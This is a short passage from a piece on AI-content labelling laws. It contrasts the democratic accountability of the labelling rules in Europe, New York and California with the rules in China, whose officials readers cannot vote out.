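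Voters can also influence the labelling laws in Europe, New York and California, which elected representatives passed. They can press those representatives to narrow an exemption or drop a label that does no good. Chinese readers may see labels on some AI writing that European publishers can leave unlabelled, but they could not vote out the officials who wrote China's rules.
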